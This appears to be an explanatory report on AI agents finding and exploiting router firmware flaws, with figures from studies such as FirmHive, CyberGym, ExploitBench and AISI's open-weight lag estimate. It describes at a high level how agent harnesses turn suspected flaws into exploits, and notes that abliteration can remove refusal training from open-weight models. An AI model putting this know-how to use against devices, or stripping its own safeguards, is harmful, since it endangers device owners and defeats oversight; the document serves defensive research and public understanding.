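# AI models in offensive cybersecurity: router vulnerabilities and uncensored open-weight models

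## Routers, software flaws and language models

Offensive cybersecurity is the practice of breaking into computer systems. Testers do it with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does, while criminals and intelligence services do it without permission. Both rely on mistakes in software, which used to take a skilled person a lot of reading and testing to find. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of that work. They search code for flaws, and some can turn a flaw into a working attack. Routers are a useful example of what this changes because nearly every home and office has one, and many are already vulnerable to publicly documented attacks.

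### What a router is and why attackers want one

A router is a small computer that passes data between networks. Data crosses the internet in packets, each labelled with the address of its destination. The router reads the address, looks up which line leads toward it and sends the packet on. The box in a typical home combines a router with a modem, which connects to the provider's line, and a wireless transmitter. Offices add firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, and gateways, which let staff connect from outside. Machines like these that carry traffic between networks are called network devices.

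Routers run firmware, the software built into a device. The maker writes it, loads it into the device's permanent memory and publishes new versions for some years. Like all software, firmware contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, and an exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do so. A patch is a corrected version of the software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched. Once someone publishes a vulnerability, it is a known flaw, and it stays usable on every device that has not received the patch.

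Most of the damage here comes from known flaws rather than zero-days. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) reports a finding that known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk facing connected devices. One reason is that a router has to face the internet, so strangers can send it traffic. Another is its long service life. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* says network hardware stays in use for six, eight or even ten years, often well past the date when the maker stops issuing updates. Hui Jun Tay, a doctoral student there, points out that owners may not notice when that date passes: "There isn't like a giant warning label that flashes up."

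People seldom update their routers. Stahie (2025), in *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?*, reports a survey by the comparison site Broadband Genie in which 84% of 3,242 broadband users said they had never done so. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) advised caution about the same survey, mainly because British internet providers now tend to supply routers with random passwords, which makes keeping the factory settings less risky than it sounds. The 84% figure may also overstate the problem, because someone whose router updates itself could truthfully answer "never". However, the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) warns that home and small-office routers often need patches installed by hand and usually lack the antivirus software that might reveal an intruder.

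That FBI notice also shows how intruders use hijacked routers. Most want the household's internet address and have little interest in the household itself. The bureau believes that a service called SocksEscort used known flaws to break into about 369,000 devices from 2020 onward and sold access to them as relays. The relays made customers' traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, which got it past filters and hid who had sent it. Customers used them for advertising fraud, bank fraud, romance scams and password guessing until police in the United States and Europe took the service down.

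States do the same on a larger scale. Most China-linked hacking groups now work through networks of hijacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries. The attacker's traffic passes through several compromised devices and usually comes out in the same region as the target. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Defenders' lists of bad addresses go out of date because the operators add new devices as owners patch or discard old ones.

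Attackers can also use a router to spy on the people connected through it. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) describes how Russian military intelligence has used hijacked routers to collect passwords and email since at least 2024. The officers broke into many routers indiscriminately and only afterwards filtered the victims for military, government and infrastructure targets, so a router can be hijacked even if its owner is of no intelligence interest.

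Organisations worry that attackers could use a neglected device at the edge of a network to reach everything behind it. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts a device as unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or patches it. A directive already requires US federal civilian agencies to manage the risk from such devices, and a separate US restriction concerns foreign-made routers.

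### How many routers are open to public attacks

Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, tried to measure the problem. Tay presented the paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. It is about responsible disclosure, the custom that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits a set time (commonly 90 days) and then informs the public.

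The custom protects owners only if the maker acknowledges every vulnerable firmware version, patches every acknowledged one, and releases working patches before the public announcement. If the maker leaves a vulnerable model off its list of affected models, the owner has no reason to suspect a problem, while an attacker who has read the published exploit can try it on similar models.

To find out how often this happens, the team collected 9,156 firmware images from eight makers, each image being one version of one device's firmware. They ran 3,569 of them, covering 566 router and camera models, in emulation, in which an ordinary computer imitates enough of the device for its firmware to work. They then replayed 54 exploits for flaws published between 2010 and 2025 against every emulated image. A public collection supplied 26 of the exploits, and the team wrote the other 28 from public information,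 choosing only those that an average programmer could recreate in less than a day.

The first pass produced 3,708 apparent hits, each a pairing of one image with one exploit. Many were false alarms, such as crashes caused by imperfect emulation or an unrelated bug. Filtering reduced the count to 2,191. The same device model often appeared in several versions, and merging those left 467 pairings of a model with an exploit.

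At least one exploit worked on 312 of the 566 models. For 422 of the 467 pairings of exploit and model, the team found no earlier public notice that the exploit affected that model. Of those 422 pairings, 260 worked against the newest firmware, so an owner who had installed every update would still be exposed. The 260 pairings involve 181 models. The team estimated that about 1.04 million devices of those 181 models were online (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.24 million), based on four weekly searches in April and May 2025 using ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

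Most of the vulnerable devices are old. The same search engine found 1.88 million that their makers no longer supported and roughly 60,800 that still had support. Replacing old routers would help, but makers share the responsibility. Of the 312 vulnerable models, 139 still had support on the day the exploit became public, and 109 of those remain undisclosed and unpatched. Makers also reuse code across products, so old flaws turn up in newer models. Of the 41 exploits that worked on at least one unsupported model, 13 also worked on a supported one.

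The team rechecked a random 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairings by hand and found 47 genuine, which is 78% (the paper reports 81.7%). At that rate, about 330 of the 422 would be genuine. Nine of the 13 errors were still crashes caused by other flaws that nobody had reported for those devices.

The figure of 1.04 million counts devices of a vulnerable model that a search engine could see. The researchers attacked no real device, so they could not check whether the flawed part of each one could be reached from the internet. But the search also misses most home devices, which are hidden behind other equipment. Tay and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound. That seems right for the number of vulnerable devices, but less certain for the number that an outsider could reach.

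The published method does not use a language model. Assembling the firmware, support records and exploits took about 32 person-months of manual work, and a capable model could help with that kind of labour.

### From a suspected flaw to a compromised network

News reports about AI and hacking often fail to distinguish between a suspected flaw, a confirmed vulnerability, a working exploit and a compromised network. These are very different, as a hypothetical example can show. A veterinary clinic has a router with a password-protected settings page.

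Somebody reading the firmware for that model notices what looks like a way to open the settings page without the password. This is only a suspected flaw, and the suspicion may well be wrong, because another part of the program may check the password later. Such suspicions are easy to produce, and a long list of them can be worse than useless to the maker, whose staff have to go through it.

The reader then gets the same router model and tries the idea, and the page opens, which confirms the vulnerability. The maker can reproduce it and write a patch. It is still unclear how much harm it could do, because the page may close again after a second or show only the clock.

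A working exploit is a procedure that reliably opens the page and changes something that matters, such as where the router sends the clinic's traffic. Developing one can take longer than all the earlier work. For some vulnerabilities nobody ever succeeds, and an attacker can at most crash the router.

The clinic's network is compromised only when someone successfully uses the exploit on the clinic's own router. However clever the exploit is, the clinic has to own that router model and have missed the patch, and the router's settings page has to be reachable from outside the network. Even then, the intruder controls the router but not yet the computer that holds the appointment book, which has its own defences.

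Much of the confusion in this subject comes from comparing numbers from different stages. The 3,708 first-pass hits in the Arizona State University test were suspected flaws, while its 1.04 million devices are those on which a public exploit probably works. The FBI estimates that criminals actually took over 369,000 routers and similar devices.

An attacker can also get in without using a software flaw, for example if the clinic never changed its router's factory password. *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, reports that a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service has been getting into critical infrastructure mainly by scanning for routers with weak or default settings, and only occasionally by exploiting software flaws. A model that is very good at finding new vulnerabilities adds little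 to such an operation.

### Language models, agents and refusals

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Computer code is also text, so the same training lets the model read and write programs. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input.

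On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. An agent looking for software flaws can open a file, run a test and try something else if the test fails. In the clinic example, it could go from suspecting a vulnerability to confirming it without human help.

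The harness is the software around the model. It supplies tools and memory and divides up the work, for instance by having one copy of the model look for flaws and another try to disprove them. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a reported success depends on both, even when a headline names only the model.

A hosted model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, runs on computers that its provider controls. People can use it only through the provider's service, so the provider can watch for misuse and cut off customers. With an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and change them. The developer cannot see what people do with the copies or recall them.

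Developers train a model to refuse requests judged harmful in much the same way as they train it to answer politely, and both habits are stored in its parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can therefore try to remove the habit of refusing, for example with an editing technique called abliteration. Customers of a hosted model cannot do this because they have no access to its parameters.

For years this mattered little to security work, because the models were not good enough at it. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* gives a short history. It was published by Irregular, which tests models for AI developers and so has some stake in the subject. Early models could explain vulnerabilities and write exploits that looked plausible, but they often raised false alarms, made things up, and could not take in enough code at once to deal with a real product. An early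 exception came in autumn 2024, when Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in the database software SQLite that existing automated testing had missed. More finds followed in 2025. In May the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, without an agent or tools, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, though the ratio of sound reports to noise was only about 1 to 50. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems detected 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier. By late in the year, Big Sleep's public list had passed 70 vulnerabilities, a Google DeepMind system called CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months, and Irregular's own test system had found three zero-days that it was not built to look for. All the products named in these finds have public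 source code. Router makers mostly ship their firmware as compiled machine instructions, which are much harder to search.

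## Finding flaws in router firmware with AI agents

When an AI agent flags suspicious code, it has produced a lead, which counts as a discovered vulnerability only once it is confirmed. Many published figures on AI and firmware count leads, so the totals fall when people check them.

### Why firmware is harder to search than source code

Programmers write source code, which is text with named functions and explanatory comments. A compiler turns it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and the comments and most of the names disappear. Router makers usually publish only the machine code. Forescout, a security company that studies network equipment, notes that the firmware typically also comes without design documents. Its researchers therefore rely on debugging tools and on gaining full control of a device before they can study it properly.

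A decompiler translates machine code into something like source code, though much of the result is guesswork. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) found that language models were poor at spotting flaws in machine code until a decompiler had translated it. They were working on Windows drivers, small programs that let Windows control hardware and that, like router firmware, mostly come without source code. The agents raised fewer false leads when the decompiler correctly recovered what kind of data each part of the program handled. During work on an Apple driver, however, the decompiler was not running, and the model still found problems using a much cruder tool.

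Devices also use many kinds of processor, each with its own machine code. Faraday's *No Spec, No Problem* describes an attempt to read the code of an undocumented chip from a vape. The company's software produced a usable translation in about two and a half hours, for roughly $25 of computing. But in a trial on a well-documented processor, ordinary code did about 91% of the work without calling a model, and Faraday admits that its "multi-agent AI" label was marketing.

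Size is another obstacle. One firmware image can contain thousands of files, including programs, scripts, settings and web pages, and a flaw may arise only when a careless setting in one file combines with a weak password check in another. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so an agent that has read forty files may no longer have access to an important line from the third.

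Suspected flaws are also harder to test in firmware than in a desktop program, which a researcher can simply run. Firmware depends on particular chips, so the researcher has to buy the device or emulate it. Imperfect emulation caused some of the false alarms that Tay and colleagues had to filter out.

Firmware differs from other software even when the source code is available. In *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026) trained models to label pieces of firmware source code as vulnerable or safe. Models trained on firmware code scored 0.58, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while models trained on the best general code collection scored 0.44.

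The lack of source code is probably becoming less of an obstacle. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two machine-code versions of a program, one from before a security fix and one from after it, with no source code and no description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks drawn from 53 widely used projects. The main tests ran with safeguards off, under access schemes for trusted researchers. The programs were not firmware images, and comparing two versions is far easier than searching one because the differences show where to look. Still, every firmware update that fixes a flaw creates a similar pair, and most router owners are slow to install updates.

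### Reading, guessing and checking

Bajaj and colleagues, who are at Arizona State University like Tay, used agents to look for flaws in firmware, the Linux kernel, Apple's operating system, Windows drivers and web applications. They describe one workflow for all of these, which is similar to how human researchers work. The agent first identifies the software's components and where outside data enters. It then narrows the search to certain parts and certain kinds of flaw, proposes specific flaws, and tests each one. Proposals that fail are discarded or sent back for more evidence, and those that pass lead to a report or a patch.

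When the team skipped this structure and simply asked an agent to point out vulnerabilities in a firmware image, its guesses were often wrong and hard to confirm. The agent did better when it could compare the firmware with the public source code of components inside it, and when it had to propose a test for each idea. The abstract of *0days on a Shoestring*, a 2026 talk at the security conference OrangeCon, is similarly dismissive of just pointing a model at a network device and asking for zero-days. But it also describes how one engineer built a semi-autonomous system for attacking consumer network devices in only a few months, so this kind of structure is within reach of a small team.

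Testing the agents' plans took a lot of human work, since people had to run commands, install tools and handle the devices. One plan called for a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended specific brands and models for the researchers to buy. Testing helped correct one agent's report of a weakness in a device's Bluetooth encryption. The recorded traffic was not encrypted, and the device's settings never activated the suspect code, so the agent withdrew the report.

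The firmware also did not fit in the context window, so the team gave each agent a speciality, such as Bluetooth or GPS, to reduce how much it had to keep track of. They also had the agents write progress notes, but the agents did not reliably keep these up to date or consistent with one another.

Bajaj and colleagues withhold the names of the firmware products because the makers have not finished dealing with the flaws. They give neither a count of the firmware flaws nor a rate of false leads, so their account is much more useful for learning how the work is done than how often it succeeds. They are more specific about other software. Most of the flaws that agents proposed in Windows drivers were not real. In about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration that had run successfully. A second round of automated review cut the list in half,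 and people still found many false reports in what remained. One demonstration exposed a company's cloud passwords, but only a developer who already had access to the company's code could trigger it, so it was no use to an outsider.

The firmware tests used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper notes that these are general-purpose models without the security specialisation of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and newer models may need less help.

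### FirmHive and its 1,802 alerts

The best source of numbers on firmware is *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an academic system called FirmHive. The system is designed around agents' limited memory. A single agent starts with the whole firmware image and can hand any part of the job to a new agent, which begins with an empty context and one narrow task and can delegate parts of that task in turn. Some agents handle folders, some handle files and some handle individual functions inside a program. They share a store of findings, so an agent can connect its own findings with those of other agents. Every finding has to be based on the output of a conventional analysis tool, which is meant to limit made-up findings.

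On the hardest task, finding complete paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, FirmHive typically created about 250 temporary agents for one firmware image. The task took an average of 2.3 hours and 17.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The arrangement made a large difference. With the same model, FirmHive produced 36.8 alerts per image on that task, compared with 2.1 for the best of the other multi-agent designs and 1.1 for a lone agent. In a manual check covering five kinds of task, 82% of FirmHive's alerts were correct, compared with 42% for the next best design and 25% for the lone agent. Zhang's team built or adapted the rival designs itself, so a specialist in one of them might have got better results from it, though probably not enough to close the seventeenfold gap in alerts.

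The choice of model mattered much less. The main tests used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. The team also tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a subset of ten images, and the share of correct alerts stayed between 68.5% and 73%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the finding may not carry over to models that differ more in capability.

The abstract reports that FirmHive found 1,802 vulnerabilities, but the body of the paper describes the same 1,802 as alerts. The team checked a random sample of 200 alerts that FirmHive had classified as real. It confirmed 142, which is the 71% precision given in the abstract, and found 42 to be false. The paper does not explain the other 16. If the 71% rate holds for all 1,802 alerts, about 1,280 are real. Of 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed as false, 26 were real.

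FirmHive's main advantage over Mango, a conventional analysis tool that uses no language model, is that it covers more kinds of flaws and files. On the same collection of firmware, Mango produced 1,109 alerts and SaTC, another conventional tool, produced 644. FirmHive's total was about 60% above Mango's, but Mango looks only for two common types of flaw in compiled programs. For those two types, FirmHive produced 1,206 alerts, only 9% more than Mango. Its other 596 alerts were for kinds of flaws that Mango does not look for, and 404 of those were outside compiled programs, for example in web pages. FirmHive can analyze a script, a settings file and a program together without anyone writing separate rules for each.

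Zhang and colleagues also used "genuine" broadly. Following Mango's convention, they counted a flaw as real if an attacker with legitimate access could exploit it, such as someone on the household's Wi-Fi with a valid password for the router. Many such flaws would be of little use to a stranger on the internet, who is the attacker in most of the router hijackings the FBI describes. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 142 could be exploited without a login.

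### Practice targets

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* concerns unknown flaws in real products. The system in *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) has a much higher success rate, but it exploits flaws that are already public. One agent scans a device, matches the services it finds to published flaws and plans a series of attacks. A second agent carries them out and reports back, so that the first can order another attempt if something fails. In 260 runs across ten attack scenarios, the system succeeded 95% of the time, and most attacks took less than two minutes on average.

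The targets were IoTGoat and Metasploitable2, two systems that security educators deliberately made vulnerable for students to practise on. The 95% success rate may not carry over to real systems. Both targets are public, and the model may well have seen solutions during training. The agents did not confirm any previously unreported flaws, although the abstract uses the term "vulnerability discovery".

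The result still matters because known flaws cause most of the damage to routers, and VEXAIoT automates working through a list of them. Conventional scanners already do part of that job, but the agents can also choose the next step and try a different approach after a failure, without supervision. The tests do not show how well this would work on ordinary devices, where an attack may fail because the owner has changed a setting or the flaw was never there.

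### What people did in four device tests

Security companies and independent researchers have published their own accounts of AI finding flaws in network devices. These accounts tend to emphasise the agent's share of the work, so it helps to check which steps the agent did and which people did.

The clearest case is Quentin Kaiser's experiment with a Netgear cable modem. According to PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, Kaiser used an agent to reverse-engineer the modem's software, identify vulnerabilities and develop working exploits against a live device. The agent did much of the analysis, but Kaiser had first obtained access to the hardware, connected the agent to a decompiler, set up debugging and written guidance specific to the target. PentesterLab considers this preparation hard to automate because it can involve extracting the firmware, identifying an unfamiliar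 processor and attaching wires to the circuit board.

The agent helped with the tedious work that follows. Embedded research involves repeatedly reloading firmware, waiting for the device to restart, reconnecting and collecting logs after each small change. PentesterLab argues that an agent that does this reliably makes more devices worth investigating because each one takes less of an expert's time, even if the agent produces no original ideas. This seems right, since a cable modem that was not worth three weeks of an expert's time may be worth three days.

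A test by the security company Claroty divided the work in a similar way. In *Hands Free: What LLM-Driven Vulnerability Research Looks Like*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the software of a device made by Zenitel. They had already spent several hours analysing a flaw by hand and wanted to see whether the model could follow the same approach. They also supplied connections to analysis tools and a file of written instructions. The "hands free" in the title refers to the work done after this preparation.

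In 2025 the company pwn.ai reported a zero-day in the firmware of Xspeeder, a Chinese maker of routers and other network equipment. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of a device without a password, and no patch existed when pwn.ai published. eSecurity Planet's *Zero-Day RCE Exposes 70,000+ XSpeeder Devices Worldwide* quotes the company's claim that this was the first remotely exploitable zero-day of its kind found by an agent, and its estimate that more than 70,000 systems running the firmware were online. Hackread's *Critical 0day flaw Exposes 70k XSpeeder Devices as Vendor Ignores Alert* describes a "swarm" of agents that emulated the devices and searched them for weaknesses.

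Red Hot Cyber, another news site, repeats pwn.ai's statement that its platform emulated the firmware, worked out where an attacker could reach it and devised a way in "without human intervention". Even if that accurately describes the run, people may still have chosen the device, obtained the firmware, built the emulation tools and confirmed the result. The company also qualifies its claim to be first with "to our knowledge". None of this makes the flaw less serious. If the account is right, agents did most of the technical work of finding a way into a commercial network device in 2025, using models that are now well behind the best.

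The fourth case involves an older TOTOLINK router, and the people who ran the test were unusually frank about the mistakes. The blogger stigward, who helped build a tool called PRIZM ZERO, ran it on one program from the router's firmware. People chose the router, partly because of its poor security record, then downloaded and unpacked the firmware and selected the program. Conventional analysis scripts flagged 236 possible flaws. An AI agent, first used at this stage, examined each one and cut the list to 99, and merging duplicates reduced it to 35.

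People then checked the 35 reports and judged 27 to be real and 8 false, so 77% of the final list was real. Two of the 27 could probably only crash the program, and several others depended on how the owner had set up the device. At least 11 were already public, so at most 16 were new. The public ones still worked on the newest firmware, much as Tay and colleagues found with other makers. The agent made some basic errors, such as confidently reporting that an attacker controlled a value when the program always used the same fixed text. The merging step also discarded some real flaws because they were close to others. In this test the language model mostly filtered the output of an older kind of tool, which was useful because 35 reports are far easier to go through than 236.

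### How much checking remains

The share of leads that turn out to be real determines how much work is left for people, and it is easy to calculate in a misleading way. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large test of AI agents on open-source software, provides an example. The agents' main task was to reproduce known flaws by writing input that crashed the program. Some of their inputs also crashed the repaired version, which meant that something other than the known flaw had caused the crash. The team collected 759 of these accidental crashes from 60 projects and looked for new vulnerabilities among them.

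It first reran all 759 inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. Researchers then worked out the cause of each crash by hand and merged the duplicates, which left 9 distinct zero-days. The paper's introduction gives 10, but 9 must be correct, because a separate search found 25 and the paper's total is 34.

People had to investigate only 35 of the 759 crashes. The other 724 no longer occurred in the latest versions, which a computer could establish by rerunning the inputs. The nine zero-days amount to 26% of the 35 crashes, compared with 1.2% of all 759. If each crash takes two hours to investigate, going through the 35 takes 70 hours, or slightly less than eight hours per zero-day, while going through all 759 would take 1,518 hours.

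The yield was higher when the agents were looking for new flaws. In the separate search of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes that led to 7 zero-days (44%), and GPT-5 caused 56 that led to 22 (39%). Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25. GPT-5 found about three times as many zero-days as GPT-4.1, but the total amount of checking also roughly tripled because the number of crashes to check per zero-day barely changed.

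Firmware lacks the easy filter that made this possible. CyberGym had the source code, so it could rebuild each program with checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. This is hard to do with a router program that exists only as machine code. If the program crashes in an emulator, the emulator may be at fault. Many router flaws also cause no crash, such as a settings page that opens without a password.

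FirmHive produced 1,802 alerts, an average of 36.8 per firmware image, which implies about 49 images. At 2.3 hours per image, the system would need less than five days to process them one after another. Assuming a person needs two hours to check whether each alert is real, checking them all would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. An expert might dismiss many alerts in minutes, but confirming a flaw on a physical device could take far longer than two hours, especially if someone has to order the device first.

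An attacker can skip most of this work because one working flaw is enough, while a maker who receives the same list has to go through all of it. Bajaj and colleagues regard automated checking as one of the main unsolved problems. They suggest that agents could next take over emulation by working out which hardware the firmware expects and imitating it. That would also remove much of the manual preparation for both attackers and makers.

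## How well models build working attacks

Someone who has confirmed a vulnerability still has to turn it into an exploit and use it against a real network. Several groups now measure how much of this language models can do, but each test covers only part of the work, and a model that leads on one part can be far behind other models on another.

### What the tests cover and what they leave out

CyberGym, a test by Wang and colleagues, covers an early part of building an attack. The agent receives a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it by causing a crash. It does not have to find the flaw itself or turn the crash into a working attack. News reports tend to blur the difference between finding a flaw and reproducing one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), for example, describes CyberGym as a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities.

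ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, starts roughly where CyberGym stops. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, describes the benchmark as a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and then builds the most powerful exploit it can.

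Software then checks for 16 achievements. The lowest are reaching the flawed code and crashing it. Higher ones include reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and controlling which instruction runs next. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where V8 runs whatever code the attacker supplies. CAISI's score is the share of achievements a model earns across all 41 flaws, so a model can score 50% by earning half the achievements on every flaw without completing any exploit.

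ExploitBench leaves out both the search for the flaw and the rest of the browser. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which ran the test itself, warned about this, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The test runs V8 alone, while a real browser confines V8 in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a hijacked program can reach. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen analyses of them during training.

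*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an AI agent attacks The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the break-in, the stage where a vulnerable router usually matters. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a complete path to the goal exists, as a joint assessment of another model points out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), but a real network may not have one.

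None of these tests involves a router in a home or office. They are probably harder than attacking routers in one respect, because Google's engineers test V8 constantly, whereas Tay and colleagues deliberately chose router exploits that an average programmer could recreate in less than a day. A model that fails to exploit V8 might still build many of those exploits. The tests are easier in another respect because the target is already set up and running, so nobody has to extract firmware or attach wires to a circuit board. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many routers a model could break into.

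### The jump in April 2026

Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's own researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), call Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

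Outside testers confirmed that models had become better at hacking. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and counts the gains from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it also dates to April, among the largest it has seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a collection of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's advantage seems to have been mainly in building exploits.

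Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, came to a similar view in June 2026 after reviewing the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. Other researchers were already finding zero-days with models that anyone could use, which is one reason to share that doubt.

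### Finding zero-days with ordinary models

Niels Provos, a security researcher formerly at Google, set out to show that finding new vulnerabilities does not require a restricted model. He described the work on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Anthropic had publicised a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Provos knew the code well because he had added it, including the flaw, in 1998.

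Provos used his own harness with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine the OpenBSD code that contained the flaw. The agent identified the flaw by reading the code but never tested it. Provos then steered a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, by hand until it could reliably crash a running copy of OpenBSD. This is weak evidence about how well models discover flaws, since he already knew that the flaw existed and which code to look at.

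Provos's later runs are more convincing. In his harness, one agent decides what to investigate next without reading the code, and other agents read and test it. They all rely on a shared journal, so each can start with an empty context window, much as in FirmHive. After some improvements, the harness found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found one of the bugs, which was 18 years old, after Provos switched to that model without changing the harness.

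One investigation of a medium-sized project cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet because it used nearly three times as many tokens at a lower price per token. A smaller model, small enough to run on a workstation, could not operate the harness at all.

Provos himself helped with the full test of a flaw that Opus had found, and he used Opus 4.7 to assess how serious GLM-5.1's discovery was. He wanted a working exploit to settle that question, but Claude refused to complete one. His evidence therefore doesn't cover completed exploits, where Mythos Preview stood out, and it is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion.

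In its first tests, in 2025, Forescout measured how well 50 models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. They included commercial models, open-source models and "underground" models advertised on criminal forums. 55% failed to identify flaws in short programs, and 93% failed to produce an exploit. Only three models, all commercial, contributed to a reliable exploit, and a researcher had to do much of the work. The underground models did badly. An uncensored open-weight model in the published results failed both finding tasks by inventing flaws, which suggests that removing refusals had not given it the skill to find real ones.

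The 2026 repeat used agents and only eight models. Forescout left out underground models because it found no convincing candidates. All eight identified the flaws in both short programs, and four wrote a working exploit for an easy target. Two of those four, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, also exploited a harder target. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, so its skill at them is unknown. Models did improve, but comparing the two rounds exaggerates how much, because Forescout chose the eight from the previous year's best performers and from models with high scores elsewhere, while the original 50 included many weak ones.

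Forescout next tested the models on OpenNDS, open-source software that shows the login page on public Wi-Fi. Many routers and access points include it, so this test was more relevant to routers than any of the benchmarks. The researchers took an old version with serious flaws that they had already found by hand, removed some of the easier ones, and asked each model five times to find a flaw that would let an outsider run code on the device. Of the 40 runs, 5 succeeded, 3 of them by Opus 4.6. In 7 runs the model found nothing suitable, and in the other 28 it reported something that was not a real flaw of the kind requested. Kimi K2.5, which had solved all the short exercises, made that mistake in all five of its runs.

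One of the Opus successes was a zero-day that Forescout's experts had missed in their own analysis and that was still present in the latest version. The team then tried an open-source harness in which Claude agents sift the output of conventional scanners. It discarded 66 of 72 alerts. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS, and two were real and new. A custom version of the harness found a fourth zero-day. Three of the four might let an attacker run code on the device, and the other can only exhaust its memory. All of this work required the source code.

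### How far open-weight models lag behind

GLM-5.1's discovery raises the question of how long a new skill stays confined to closed models. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. During the lag, a provider can monitor everyone who uses the skill, and defenders can prepare for when that monitoring is no longer possible.

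In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by pairing models with similar results and comparing their release dates. The 70 short tasks covered skills such as reverse engineering and exploit building. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded beginner, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

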